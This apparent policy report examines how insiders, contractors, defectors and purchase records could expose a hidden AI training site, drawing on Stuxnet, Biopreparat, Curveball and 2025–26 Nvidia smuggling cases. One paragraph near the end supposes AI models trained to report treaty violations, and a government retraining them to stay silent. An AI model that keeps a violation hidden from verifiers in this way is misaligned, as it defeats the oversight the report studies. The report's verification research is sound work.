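The first four companies design and install automatic controls for ordinary factories and possibly for secret customers. Control-Gostar Jahed had about 30 full-time employees in its Tehran office and more than 50 in its workshop. Kaspersky is less sure about the fifth company because the network's name, "Kala", could also refer to Kala Naft, another firm under sanctions.

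An infected contractor could bring Stuxnet into the plant on a laptop or a memory stick. The contractor's own files were also worth stealing. Stuxnet collected design files for industrial control systems, and Kaspersky believes that Foolad Technic had drawings and plans for many of Iran's largest industrial companies on its network. An intelligence service could therefore learn about a guarded site from a contractor's computers without getting anything into the site.

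The last part of the route is an inference, because Kaspersky does not trace a copy from any of the five companies into Natanz. It says only that targeting them was "probably successful". Symantec's sample also covers only some of the known infections, so there may have been other starting points.

Stuxnet then spread through the contractors' ordinary customers, much further than its makers had apparently intended. In April 2010 it spread from Behpajooh to a network that probably belonged to Mobarakeh Steel, Iran's largest steelmaker. Within a few months it had infected thousands of computers, some of them in Russia and Belarus.

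### The engineer from Dubai

The attackers may have had a person inside Natanz before they infected these companies. *Revealed*, by Zetter and Modderkolk (Yahoo News, 2019), reported that the Dutch intelligence service AIVD had recruited an Iranian engineer who entered the plant as a mechanic from a front company. An earlier front company had failed to get access, partly because the Iranians were already suspicious, according to a summary by SecAlerts. Dark Reading's *Iranian 'Mole' Carried Stuxnet to Iranian Nuclear Facility* reports that one source called the engineer "the most important way of getting the virus into Natanz".

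In January 2024, the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant gave a different account. It identified the man as Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer whom the AIVD had recruited in 2005. According to Babel, van Sabben had an Iranian wife and worked for a transport company in Dubai, which let him deliver special equipment to Iran. DutchNews.nl's *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024) reports that the newspaper's investigation took two years and included interviews with 19 people from the Dutch intelligence services. One source said that van Sabben had installed a water pump containing Stuxnet at Natanz.

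The claim that a water pump carried Stuxnet is the weakest part of this story. Ralph Langner, who had analyzed Stuxnet in detail, objected that "a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet", according to SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware Into Iranian*. Michael Hayden, who ran the CIA at the time, could not confirm the claim because the information was still classified. The date of van Sabben's death in a motorcycle accident is also unclear, since SecurityWeek puts it two weeks after the attack and DutchNews.nl puts it two years after the sabotage in 2007.

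Van Sabben may not have known what he was carrying. In Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Van Nispen (SP)* (2024), a Dutch minister cites the legal duty of secrecy and declines to discuss any Dutch role. The cybersecurity researcher Wouter Scherpenisse says in Erasmus School of Law's *The Stuxnet Operation* that active participation by the AIVD "cannot be stated with certainty".

The 2019 and 2024 reports both say that someone with a plausible technical job got into Natanz. This is easier to believe than the claim about the pump, but Huib Modderkolk worked on both reports, so they are not independent. Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, then Iran's president, also blamed outside supplies. In November 2010 he said that enemies had damaged some centrifuges with software "they had installed in electronic parts", according to Iran International's *New Revelations Shed More Light On Sabotage Of Iran Nuclear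 Program*.

The attackers may have used the engineer first and the infected contractors' computers later. The versions of Stuxnet that Kaspersky traced date from 2009 and 2010, two years or more after the engineer's reported visits.

### What still crosses an air gap

An air gap stops an attacker from connecting to a site, but the equipment inside still needs maintenance.

| What enters | Why the site needs it | What an intelligence service could gain |
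|---|---|---|
| Specialists | To repair unfamiliar equipment | A description of the site and its location |
| Laptops | To adjust and diagnose machines | Configuration files and error logs |
| Replacement parts | To replace whatever fails | A way to bring in altered hardware |
| Software updates | To correct faults | A way to bring in altered software |

The companies behind these deliveries have offices, former employees and other customers outside the site. An intelligence service can recruit one of their technicians or break into their computers, and the site's guards will have no chance to notice. It can also set up its own supplier, as the Dutch service reportedly did.

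Unlike a saboteur, who has to get something into the site, a verifier only needs to get information out, and visiting specialists take information with them when they go home. They may not know that their visit mattered, so a verifier might have to ask them the right question instead of waiting for a whistleblower.

Natanz is better evidence that contractors can provide a way into a known site than that they can reveal a hidden one, because analysts knew where the plant was years before Stuxnet. To find a hidden site, a verifier would do better with a source like Tinner, who could see what several customers were buying. Suppose a maintenance company has 200 customers, one of which is a secret site. A technician who serves ten customers chosen at random has a 5 percent chance of visiting it. The dispatcher who schedules all the visits will have its address, unless the customer gives a false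 one and picks up the technicians elsewhere.

### The specialists an AI site admits

Each of the main suppliers to an AI site would see a different part of it.

| Specialist | Typical work | What the visit reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling | Servicing chillers, pumps and coolant lines | How much heat the site produces |
| Power | Testing transformers, switchgear and batteries | How much electricity it uses, and how suddenly the load changes |
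| Networking | Replacing switches and tracing bad connections | Roughly how many chips work together |
| Servers | Diagnosing faults that spare parts do not fix | The type of chip and often the number of racks |

A cooling mechanic could estimate the size of the reference site fairly well by counting its chillers. If a large chiller removes about five megawatts of heat, the site needs about 20 of them, far more than a furniture warehouse would need. A lawful data center of the same size would need just as many, so the mechanic's account is useful only if the verifier knows what the owner has declared.

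The server specialist is the best source. Three standard servers with eight H100s each would exceed the limit that Scher and colleagues propose for unmonitored sites, so anyone who saw one row of them at an undeclared address could report a violation. Under an agreement that limits training runs instead of hardware, the same report would only justify an inspection.

Such visits are ordinary at commercial data centers. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026), published on the security website Lawfare, describes buildings where several companies rent space for their servers. These shared facilities make up more than 90 percent of public data centers and about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. Short-term local contractors often swap the servers. Shah and Feldman warn that a technician with regular access could plant surveillance equipment or replace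 a component with an altered one.

They cite no case in which a technician has done this at an AI data center, and their concern is Chinese spying on American companies, not treaty violations, but the same access would help a verifier. The operators of a secret site would be unlikely to rent space alongside other tenants, and they could search their technicians far more thoroughly than a commercial landlord does. But they may have to recruit those technicians from the same trade, where former colleagues and employment agencies know who has left.

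Strict screening would not reveal a secret training site, because lawful operators also have good reason to search a technician's bag. Shah and Feldman want regulators to require personnel checks and hardware vetting for sensitive AI projects, and IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* predicts that countries such as China and Russia will target AI data centers for theft or sabotage.

### Could a permanent crew replace them?

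A state could train its own crew and keep all outsiders away. This should succeed for the routine work of hardware technicians, electricians and cooling mechanics.

Specialized work takes more people than its volume suggests. If the site has eight important types of equipment and needs three experts on each, so that one is nearly always available, it must hire 24 more employees. They would be idle much of the time and still have less experience than the manufacturer's engineers. A fault that occurs every five years at one site will occur 20 times a year across 100 similar sites, so the manufacturer's engineers will have seen it often, while the permanent crew may never have seen it.

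Buying a supplier does not protect it from attack either. Iran's atomic energy organization bought Kalaye Electric, a private company, and kept its name, which means "electric goods", to help disguise its work. If Kaspersky correctly identified the fifth company as Kalaye Electric, Stuxnet's makers attacked it anyway.

Some work is difficult without the manufacturer's help, even for a skilled crew. The delays below are rough assumptions for a site without that help.

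| Problem | Why the crew needs the manufacturer | Cost of doing without |
|---|---|---|
| Damage inside a chip's sealed package | Repair requires factory equipment | The crew discards the chip and uses a spare |
| A chiller's compressor fails | Rebuilding it takes special parts and tools | With one of 20 chillers off for three weeks, the site loses about one day of computing |
| One of two main transformers fails | Only a specialized factory can rebuild it | With half the power, a 29-day run takes 58 days |
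| A firmware bug stops every server | The manufacturer has the source code, and chips may reject software without its digital signature | If a workaround takes two weeks, a 29-day run takes 43 days |

A stock of spares would solve the first three problems. The state could buy an extra chiller and transformer before the site opens, though a large transformer is a conspicuous purchase. Spares would not fix a firmware bug, because every replacement server would have the same bug. The crew could go back to older firmware or avoid whatever triggers the bug, but it might have to find the solution by trial and error.

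If the site's $3 billion worth of chips are useful for four years, a complete shutdown wastes about $2 million a day, or nearly $30 million over two weeks. A government that has already risked being caught would probably accept that loss to keep a foreign engineer out, though it would also have to hide the site for two more weeks.

Even engineers from a domestic chipmaker would have other customers and an office outside the site. If the chips were imported, the state could send a broken server to a declared data center and ask the manufacturer for help from there. The manufacturer might then notice that the data center was reporting more failures than its declared hardware could plausibly produce.

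The crew will need outside help most in the first months, especially with unfamiliar hardware. A verifier therefore has the best chance of finding a talkative contractor while the site is being equipped, before the main training run. The engineer in the Yahoo News account reportedly got into Natanz in early 2007, when Iran was still installing centrifuges in its main hall.

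## Biopreparat: a hidden treaty violation and the defectors who exposed it

A contractor who has seen the equipment inside a site may still not know whether the site breaks an agreement, because much equipment also has lawful uses. Tanks that grow bacteria for vaccines can also grow anthrax. The Soviet Union used this overlap to hide a biological weapons program behind Biopreparat, an organization that officially did civilian medical research.

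The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans developing and producing biological weapons. Britain's draft also banned research and provided for verification, but American and Soviet negotiators deleted both parts, according to a University of Maryland (2013) presentation by the historian Milton Leitenberg. Inspectors therefore had no right to enter Soviet laboratories. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the secret order to create Biopreparat to 1971, a year before the Soviet Union signed the convention.

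### A weapons program with a civilian front

FAS's *Biological Weapons* estimates that the whole Soviet program employed 25,000 to 32,000 people at its peak. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, later put the figure at about 60,000. Site counts also differ, partly because some include factories that would have made weapons only in wartime. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and plants under civilian cover. Leitenberg lists five main Biopreparat sites and 40 smaller ones.

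Biopreparat's institutes devoted about 15 percent of their work to real civilian projects to make their cover believable. Each institute also had two cover stories, which Soviet officials called legends. Local residents heard the open legend, that the institute did civilian research. Some of the staff heard the closed legend, that it worked on defenses against biological weapons, which the convention allows. Only people with a special clearance officially knew that the work was offensive. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, 30 of the 4,200 employees had this clearance, or 0.7 percent. The same share of 30,000 people would be about 210.

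Many others must have guessed what the work was for. Igor Domaradsky, a senior scientist in the program, said that only someone very naive could have failed to understand it. But a guess is not much use to a foreign government, so an estimate of leak risk based on staff size should count the few hundred people with proof separately from the thousands with suspicions.

A secret training site could also have two legends. Its managers could tell the neighbors that it forecasts the weather, and tell most of the engineers that it trains a permitted defense model. How well the second legend works depends on what the agreement limits. If the agreement limits the size of training runs, an engineer has to know how large the whole run is to recognize a violation. Under a limit on hardware, like the one Scher and colleagues propose, a technician needs only to count the servers and know that nobody has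 declared the site.

### Sverdlovsk and the years of suspicion

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 64 people. When the United States raised the outbreak publicly in 1980, Soviet officials replied that the victims had eaten meat from infected animals. Soviet doctors were still presenting this explanation to American scientists in 1988. Anthrax does occur naturally in livestock, and some of the Americans found the explanation plausible.

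Local evidence eventually disproved it. Two pathologists in Sverdlovsk had kept tissue samples showing that the victims had inhaled the spores. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson then mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. The team published these findings in 1994, 15 years after the accident.

Meanwhile, the United States complained to Moscow six or seven times. The Soviet foreign ministry answered that the Americans were harming the convention. The British microbiologist David Kelly recalls in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) that by the mid-1980s, Britain and the United States had an impressive collection of intelligence pointing to an offensive program. It was not convincing enough for their leaders to confront the Soviet leadership. Satellite photographs could show a fermentation plant, but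 not whether it was meant for vaccines or weapons.

### Why so few people talked

Many participants believed that the United States was cheating too. The former weapons scientists Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had all attended briefings where the KGB, the Soviet security service, told them that the United States had an offensive program. Some thought the briefings were crude propaganda, but they had no way to check. The United States had in fact ended its program in 1969 and destroyed its weapons over the next few years.

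American intelligence may have made the KGB's claim easier to believe. Until 1971, the FBI and the US Army used double agents to pass false documents to the Soviet Union, partly to suggest that the American program continued in secret. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls this campaign unfortunate because it may have reinforced what Soviet officials already believed. But Leitenberg found no mention of it in the available Politburo documents, and none of his informants had heard of it, so its influence is unproven.

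Scientists at Biopreparat also say that nobody told them about the convention. The newspaper *Pravda* reported in 1975 that the convention had taken effect but left out its first two articles, which contain the ban and the duty to destroy existing stocks. A scientist who did know the rules had nowhere safe to report a violation. The convention had no inspectorate, and two KGB departments in each institute controlled the institute's security, records and communications. Staff also had limits on travel and used postal addresses like those that hid the closed cities.

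Leitenberg concludes that only four leaders knew everything about the program, and that the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, was not one of them. A foreign spy in the wrong ministry could therefore have sincerely reported that the program did not exist.

### What Pasechnik revealed

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to France in October 1989. Leitenberg gives the October date and Kelly says late 1989, but Zilinskas puts the defection in March. Pasechnik later said he had wanted the West to know about the program so that someone would stop it.

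He could explain the purpose of work that looked innocent from outside, because he had managed it. He knew that institutes with different official owners belonged to one weapons program, and he knew roughly how large it was. FAS reports that the effort he described was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. Analysts could also compare his account with the images and reports they had collected for years. The older material helped to show that he was truthful, and he explained what it meant.

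Britain and the United States confronted the Soviet government on May 15, 1990. Alibek had to take Biopreparat's written denial to a deputy foreign minister, Viktor Karpov. Karpov said he knew "none of what is written here is true".

British and American experts first visited four of the institutes in January 1991, 15 months after Pasechnik's defection. The reference site could perform 10^27 operations in less time than that. The long negotiations over the visits gave Soviet officials time to clean up and prepare their stories. Kelly, who took part in every visit, describes what the teams met:

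- At Obolensk, staff kept them out of the plague laboratories by claiming a quarantine.
- At Vector, technical staff admitted working on smallpox, and senior officials then contradicted them.
- At Pasechnik's old institute, the hosts said that special milling machines were for grinding salt.

Pasechnik knew these sites well, so the visitors could recognize many of the lies. Kelly says the visits confirmed the intelligence but did not produce a "smoking gun".

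### Alibek's departure and Yeltsin's admission

The Soviet side demanded visits in return, and Alibek joined the team that toured four American sites in December 1991. He saw dilapidated weapons bunkers and abandoned filling lines. The Soviet team officially claimed that the United States had mothballed its program and could restart it. Alibek resigned soon after the tour, which he later said had convinced him that there was no American program.

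Kelly thinks the demand for reciprocal visits was harmful because it drew attention away from Soviet violations. Pfizer opened two sites to Russian visitors only after Vice President Al Gore intervened, and the drug industry's anger over the visits contributed to the American rejection of a verification protocol in 2001. Yet if Alibek's account is accurate, one of the reciprocal visits ended the belief that had kept him loyal. A state that wants defectors from a rival's secret AI project may gain by showing the rival's engineers that it has no such project.

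Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992 and ordered the program to end that April. He also acknowledged that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths, which occurred while he was the region's Communist Party chief. Alibek did not leave for the United States until that fall, so his defection cannot explain the admission. Pasechnik's information and American pressure helped bring it about, but so did the collapse of the Soviet Union. Kelly doubts that the investigation could have taken place in earlier years. A stable government might have kept denying Pasechnik's account for another decade.

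Alibek had a better overview of Biopreparat than Pasechnik and could confirm that Soviet officials had deceived the visitors. But even a source who is truthful about his own work can be unreliable about a colleague's. Alibek later claimed that the Soviet Union had developed biological warheads for its SS-18 missile, but Leitenberg notes that the claim was missing from his original debriefings and that American intelligence does not believe it.

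Where the two men had worked also limited what they knew. Even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn how the military planned to use the weapons. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that in September 1992, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to set up working groups to consider visits to military laboratories, which would include "talks with the personnel" and samples. British and American inspectors never got into those laboratories. Since Vladimir Putin came to power, Russian officials have gone back to saying that the Soviet program was purely defensive.

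### A technician with a camera

Mordechai Vanunu had a much lower rank than either of them. He was a technician at Israel's nuclear center near Dimona until 1985 and secretly took about 60 photographs there. He opposed Israel's nuclear weapons, which the country has never officially acknowledged. In 1986, he gave his story to the British newspaper *The Sunday Times*, which had nuclear physicists question him before publishing it.

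Foreign governments had known about Dimona since about 1960, but its plutonium plant was underground, and American visitors had missed it. Vanunu had worked inside the plant, and experts used his description of its equipment and output to estimate that Israel had 100 to 200 nuclear weapons, far more than most outsiders had thought. He did not expose a treaty violation, because Israel had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But his case shows that a technician can reveal the scale of a program if he sees the production line and brings evidence that specialists can examine.

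The newspaper failed to keep him safe. While it was still checking his story, an Israeli agent persuaded him to fly from London to Rome, where other agents drugged him and took him to Israel by ship. He spent 18 years in prison.

### Curveball and the cost of believing a liar

In 1999, an Iraqi engineer named Rafid al-Janabi asked for asylum in Germany. He told German intelligence he had helped build mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The Americans, who knew him by the code name Curveball, received nearly 100 reports of his claims, but apparently only one American official met him before the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

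There were warnings that al-Janabi's account was unreliable. He said that trucks drove in and out of one building at a place where satellite images showed a wall. Some analysts supposed that the wall was temporary or a deception. Another source seemed to support him, but American intelligence had already labeled that source a fabricator. In February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell nevertheless presented the mobile laboratories to the United Nations Security Council as fact. Within days, UN inspectors visited the building and found that the wall was permanent. In 2011, al-Janabi admitted that he had lied and said he had wanted to bring down Saddam Hussein.

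He had a strong reason to invent such a story, but honest defectors also want asylum and often hate their governments, so motive alone is a poor test. A better test is to ask about something an impostor is unlikely to know. Suppose nine in ten genuine insiders could describe the cooling system of a suspected training site, but only one in 50 impostors could guess it. A correct description would then multiply the odds that a claimant is genuine by 45. If one claimant in ten is genuine, that would raise the chance from 10 to 83 percent.

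Passing this test would show only that the person had been inside. Al-Janabi had worked for an Iraqi engineering center, and he mixed true details with false claims. The verifier therefore needs independent evidence of the violation itself, such as a count of the servers. Reports that all come from the same person are not independent, even when different agencies deliver them.

### Giving insiders a safe way to report

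Proposals for AI agreements are meant to give researchers what Biopreparat's scientists lacked. Scher suggests that leaders publicly declare secret AI development a serious offense, even when a superior orders it, and that researchers be trained on the rules and on how to report violations. These steps would make it harder for a government to do what *Pravda* did in 1975, but they would not stop a security service from telling engineers that every other country is cheating.

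Baker and colleagues assume that a government may watch its employees and tamper with their computers, so they do not rely on an anonymous website. They propose that the verifier secure a building near the workplace, and that the employer regularly send relevant staff there for private visits of equal length. Observers would then be unable to tell which visitors had talked. During a visit, employees could compare the government's declarations with what they know from their own work. Someone who had been told only a cover story might still notice that a declaration was false.

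The staff of a secret site would not be on the visiting list. The verifier could check publication records for missing names, and anyone sent in place of an absent colleague could reveal the substitution. Builders, suppliers, and finance and legal staff outside the site may also know about an undeclared data center, so the verifier could learn from them.

Private visits offer less protection when few people know the secret. If a verifier asks to inspect one hall that only 12 employees know about, the government can question all of them and threaten their families. The verifier could wait until it has a second reason to ask, such as a satellite image, but the training run would continue in the meantime.

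Governments can also offer money. Scher notes that the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. A reward is of little use to an engineer who cannot leave the country or explain where the money came from. It may also attract fabricators like al-Janabi, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when independent evidence confirms the claim.

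### Asylum for whole families

Scher proposes that asylum guarantees extend to a whistleblower's family. Alibek took his wife and children with him, but he left when the Soviet state had just collapsed and its borders were easier to cross. A government can prevent such an escape by holding researchers' passports, as some Chinese AI companies reportedly do, or by never letting researchers travel at the same time as their children. Parents and siblings would usually stay behind in any case.

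Asylum also has to last, as the case of Hussein Kamel shows. Kamel, a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had run Iraq's weapons programs, fled to Jordan with his family in August 1995 and spoke to UN inspectors. Iraq then handed over many documents it had hidden. Kamel was isolated and unhappy in exile, and he went home six months later after Saddam promised to pardon him. Gunmen killed him and several of his relatives within days.

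An asylum offer is therefore most useful to people who are already abroad with their families or have no close relatives at home. A government that understands this will prefer to hire people whose families it can reach. That excludes some of the best candidates but makes the staff less likely to defect.

### Interviews under pressure

The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview a facility's staff, but the inspected state may have representatives present, so employees may have to tell the truth in front of their government. Interviews can still be useful when staff reveal something by mistake. The technical staff at Vector who admitted the smallpox work were probably not trying to expose it.

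The Security Council went further before the Iraq war. Resolution 1441, adopted in November 2002, gave inspectors the right to interview Iraqis in private and to take them and their families out of the country for the interviews. Hans Blix, the chief inspector, said that by early March 2003 the inspectors had asked 38 people for private interviews and only ten had accepted on the inspectors' terms. Others insisted on a tape recorder or a witness, probably so they could prove to their government what they had said. Nobody had left Iraq for an interview.

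Iraq no longer had the weapons the inspectors were looking for, so the scientists' reluctance was a sign of fear, not of a hidden program. That fear kept them from giving convincing evidence of innocence. A verifier that treated every nervous AI engineer as a suspect would also be mistaking fear for guilt. Lie detectors would not solve this problem. Scher wants more research on them but acknowledges that scientists have not established that polygraphs screen people reliably.

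Making interviews compulsory for large groups would help, because accepting one would then not look disloyal. The government could still rehearse employees' answers and threaten to harm their relatives. The verifier's best chance would be to ask many people about small details, such as shift times or deliveries, because a rehearsed group may contradict itself on these.

### Spies, and evidence that others will accept

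National intelligence services don't need the suspected state's permission. A recruited agent can also stay in the job, so the family is in danger only if the security service discovers the agent. Espionage therefore depends less than any other personnel method on getting relatives out quickly. However, the agent has to avoid discovery while communicating in secret for months or years.

Baker and colleagues suggest that countries with weak intelligence services could rely on rivals, such as the United States and China, to check each other. After Curveball, many governments would hesitate to accept one rival's accusation against the other without proof, but releasing the proof could expose the source. An inspection avoids this problem if it finds evidence that everyone can see. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows any member to request a short-notice inspection that the accused state cannot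 refuse, but according to Scher, no member has ever used this right.

AI systems might one day report violations too. Baker and colleagues mention requiring developers to train AI models that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A government could retrain such a model not to report them, although it could not use threats against family as it can with human staff. At an air-gapped site, the model would also have no way to contact a verifier.

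## Smuggled Nvidia servers: what purchases and payments reveal

Companies sometimes disclose banned equipment to get a loan. On November 27, 2026, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese firms had installed servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center. Shipping these chips to China without an American license has always been illegal. The reporters found the servers in financing documents because the firms had offered them as collateral.

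Chip smuggling is the best available test of whether purchases and payments would expose a hidden stock of chips, because both the smugglers and the authorities have had years of practice. Smuggling breaks American export law, though, rather than a treaty on AI training.

### A loan in Shanghai

One of the firms, Shanghai Shuoyao, pledged a GB300 NVL72 rack to a local bank for a loan of 96 million yuan (about $14 million), according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, which carries the Bloomberg report. Bloomberg looked up the rack's serial number, which was in the filing, in a public warranty database and found that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company, had built the rack. Such a rack holds 72 chips, or about 180 H100-equivalents, and normally costs around $4 million, so the bank probably had other security.

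The second firm, Shanghai Kezhan, listed a Blackwell server and 32 servers with older H200 chips. It borrowed from a leasing company owned by a Shanghai government agency. Kezhan's documents had no serial numbers, so these machines are harder to trace.

Lenders register collateral so that a borrower cannot pledge the same machine twice. The borrowers had little reason to hide the servers from Chinese officials, because selling export-controlled chips is legal within China.

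Reuters searched a credit registry run by China's central bank and found more equipment. The Standard's *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 million in AI servers in China* (2026) reports up to 764 servers and modules, many of them apparently at the same site. Reuters cautions that the records do not prove the chips were banned. One entry describes 1,024 chips with a combined computing power of "989 PFLOPs". That is close to the peak of 1,024 H100s, but also of 1,024 H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023.

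The registry also lists more than 10,000 Nvidia network cards at the site. Operators usually install about one card per chip, so the cards suggest a cluster of around 10,000 chips, a tenth as many as at the reference site. A verifier who cannot find the chips in a company's records may still be able to estimate their number from accessories such as network cards.

### What remains alleged

The site attracted attention because of Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman with ties to several of its investors. In 2023 she founded Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed once used a picture of the Shanghai project to illustrate its largest data center to investors. Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed sent any hardware there.

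Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says Huang left in August 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Shanghai Shuoyao describes its dealings with Megaspeed as ordinary business. American officials suspect Huang of spying for China, which calls the accusation "groundless". NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* reports that no court has made such a finding and the Justice Department has not charged Megaspeed.

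Gigabyte at first refused to tell Bloomberg who had bought the rack. Three days after the report, a Gigabyte spokesman said the company had legally shipped it as a sample to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, The Rakyat Post reported. The customer, whom Gigabyte did not name, had signed an agreement not to resell it to restricted destinations. Nobody has publicly explained how a rack weighing more than 1.5 tons got from Malaysia to Shanghai.

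One shipment in a May 2025 customs record may have made the same trip. Kezhan received $11 million of equipment by air from Malaysia, described as "storage chassis" (cases for storage servers). But the product code on the form was for computing servers, and each unit cost $264,108, far too much for a chassis and about right for a server with H100s or H200s. At that price, the shipment contained about 42 units. A customs officer could have noticed the mismatch the same day, but it did not become public for 18 months.

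### Counting Megaspeed's chips

In December 2025, Bloomberg compared Megaspeed's imports with its known hardware. Customs records from Malaysia and Indonesia showed that the company had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment since 2023, containing 136,000 chips, according to a summary on MEXC. Nvidia staff who visited Megaspeed's data centers counted servers equivalent to about 86,000 chips, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the missing chips at about 111,000 H100-equivalents, more than the reference site needs.

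The gap does not prove the chips went to China, since some could have been in storage or waiting for a building to be ready. Nvidia said it had also inspected warehouses and that the hardware had not gone to China, but it would not say whether the stored chips accounted for the whole gap. Crypto News Navigator reports that by mid-December Nvidia claimed to have located "substantially" all of the products. Malaysia's prime minister said in November 2026 that there was no evidence of Megaspeed's hardware leaving the country, although his trade ministry was still investigating. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to count its chips.

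Megaspeed's finances had already shown warning signs. Thairath Online reports that the company had imported equipment worth thousands of times its available cash without explaining who was paying. Nvidia had approved it as a partner within four days of its creation.

The American government opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list the next month, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Yet the customs records show another batch of Blackwell chips arriving that November. Megaspeed may have ordered them before June or bought them from a server maker, since server makers also sell Nvidia's chips. The Commerce Department did not put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist until November 23, 2026, about two years after the investigation began.

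### Supermicro and the dummy servers

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Supermicro: a co-founder, a manager in Taiwan and an outside broker. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, they used a company in Southeast Asia as a false end user. The company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, then had many of them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China. Servers worth at least $510 million were allegedly sent there in a few weeks in April and May 2025.

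These are accusations, and the law presumes the defendants innocent. Fortune (2026) reports that prosecutors have not accused Supermicro itself, though the company had violated export controls before. Its chief executive says the three deceived the company.

The prosecutors have not said what started their investigation, but Supermicro's compliance staff had become suspicious as the customer's orders grew. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) describes how the compliance staff stopped shipments and began audits. The co-founder and the manager allegedly got the shipments released. The manager also allegedly arranged a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if the customer had enough data center space for its purchases.

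When auditors visited a warehouse in August 2025, they allegedly saw dummies, non-working copies of servers that had already gone to China. The warehouse's surveillance cameras filmed the broker and a colleague using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto dummies before a government inspection in December. Investigators also learned what the defendants had written to each other on encrypted apps, probably from a phone or from someone in the conversation. The payments had passed through New York banks, whose records American prosecutors can demand.

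Inspectors could defeat this trick by switching on a few machines. If a tenth of the servers in a warehouse are dummies, testing ten at random gives a 65 percent chance of finding at least one:

1 − 0.9^10 = 0.65.

If half the servers are dummies, the chance of detecting one is 99.9 percent. But detecting a dummy only proves that real servers are missing. To find them, investigators would still need the shipping records or someone who knew the route.

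### How long discovery took

A bank transfer helped expose a smaller scheme. According to court documents quoted by The Wire China, a company called Fortune Global wired $1.5 million to the trading firm Hao Global on January 15, 2025. Two days later, a man named Hsu paid the computer maker Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 2,400 Nvidia chips. The matching sums suggest Fortune Global was paying for an order placed in someone else's name.

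| Case | Record or person that gave it away | When the deal took place | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rack in Shanghai | Loan filing with a serial number | Late 2025 | November 2026 |
| Kezhan's air shipment | Customs form with an implausible price | May 2025 | November 2026 |
| Megaspeed's missing chips | Customs records compared with Nvidia's counts | 2023 to November 2025 | December 2025 |
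| Supermicro servers | Unknown at first, later audits, messages and camera footage | 2024 to 2025 | March 2026 |
| Hao Global's order | Matching bank transfers | January 2025 | December 2025 |

Apart from the latest Megaspeed imports, each disclosure came at least ten months after the deal, long enough for the reference site to perform 10^27 operations. The comparison is a little unfair to investigators, because they can know about a case long before the public does, and a secret site cannot start training until its chips have been delivered and installed. If filling the site takes a year, an investigation that begins with the first deliveries might finish before the largest run does.

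Late discovery is also useful because smugglers make repeated shipments. Epoch AI points out that catching one smuggler can reveal all of that person's earlier shipments, so smuggled chips are easier to detect than to intercept. For a government that fears being caught more than losing the hardware, detection is almost as bad as interception.

### Epoch AI's estimate of the total

Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median is about a third of China's total computing power and enough to fill the reference site more than six times. Epoch combined one estimate of chips leaving lawful supply chains with another of chips for sale in China.

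The first estimate starts with known cases, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for 252,000 of them. Epoch AI then reduces the total for false or exaggerated allegations and divides it by the share of smuggling that investigators have noticed. A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose that three quarters of the Supermicro servers, half of Megaspeed's missing chips and everything in the smaller cases went to China. That makes 192,000 H100-equivalents. If 80 percent of the reporting is accurate and investigators have noticed a quarter of all smuggling, the total is:

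192,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 = about 610,000.

Epoch AI's full calculation gives a median of 530,000. The result depends mostly on the assumed detection rate. In the simplified calculation, a rate of 80 percent lowers the total to 190,000, and a rate of 10 percent raises it to 1.5 million. Because nobody can measure how much chip smuggling goes unnoticed, Epoch AI chose its median rate of 25 percent partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

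The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. Journalists had found dozens of vendors in China, so Epoch AI assumes there were 38 to 150 in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025. It assumes most sell between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then adds an allowance for buyers who avoid these vendors and arrives at a median of 700,000.

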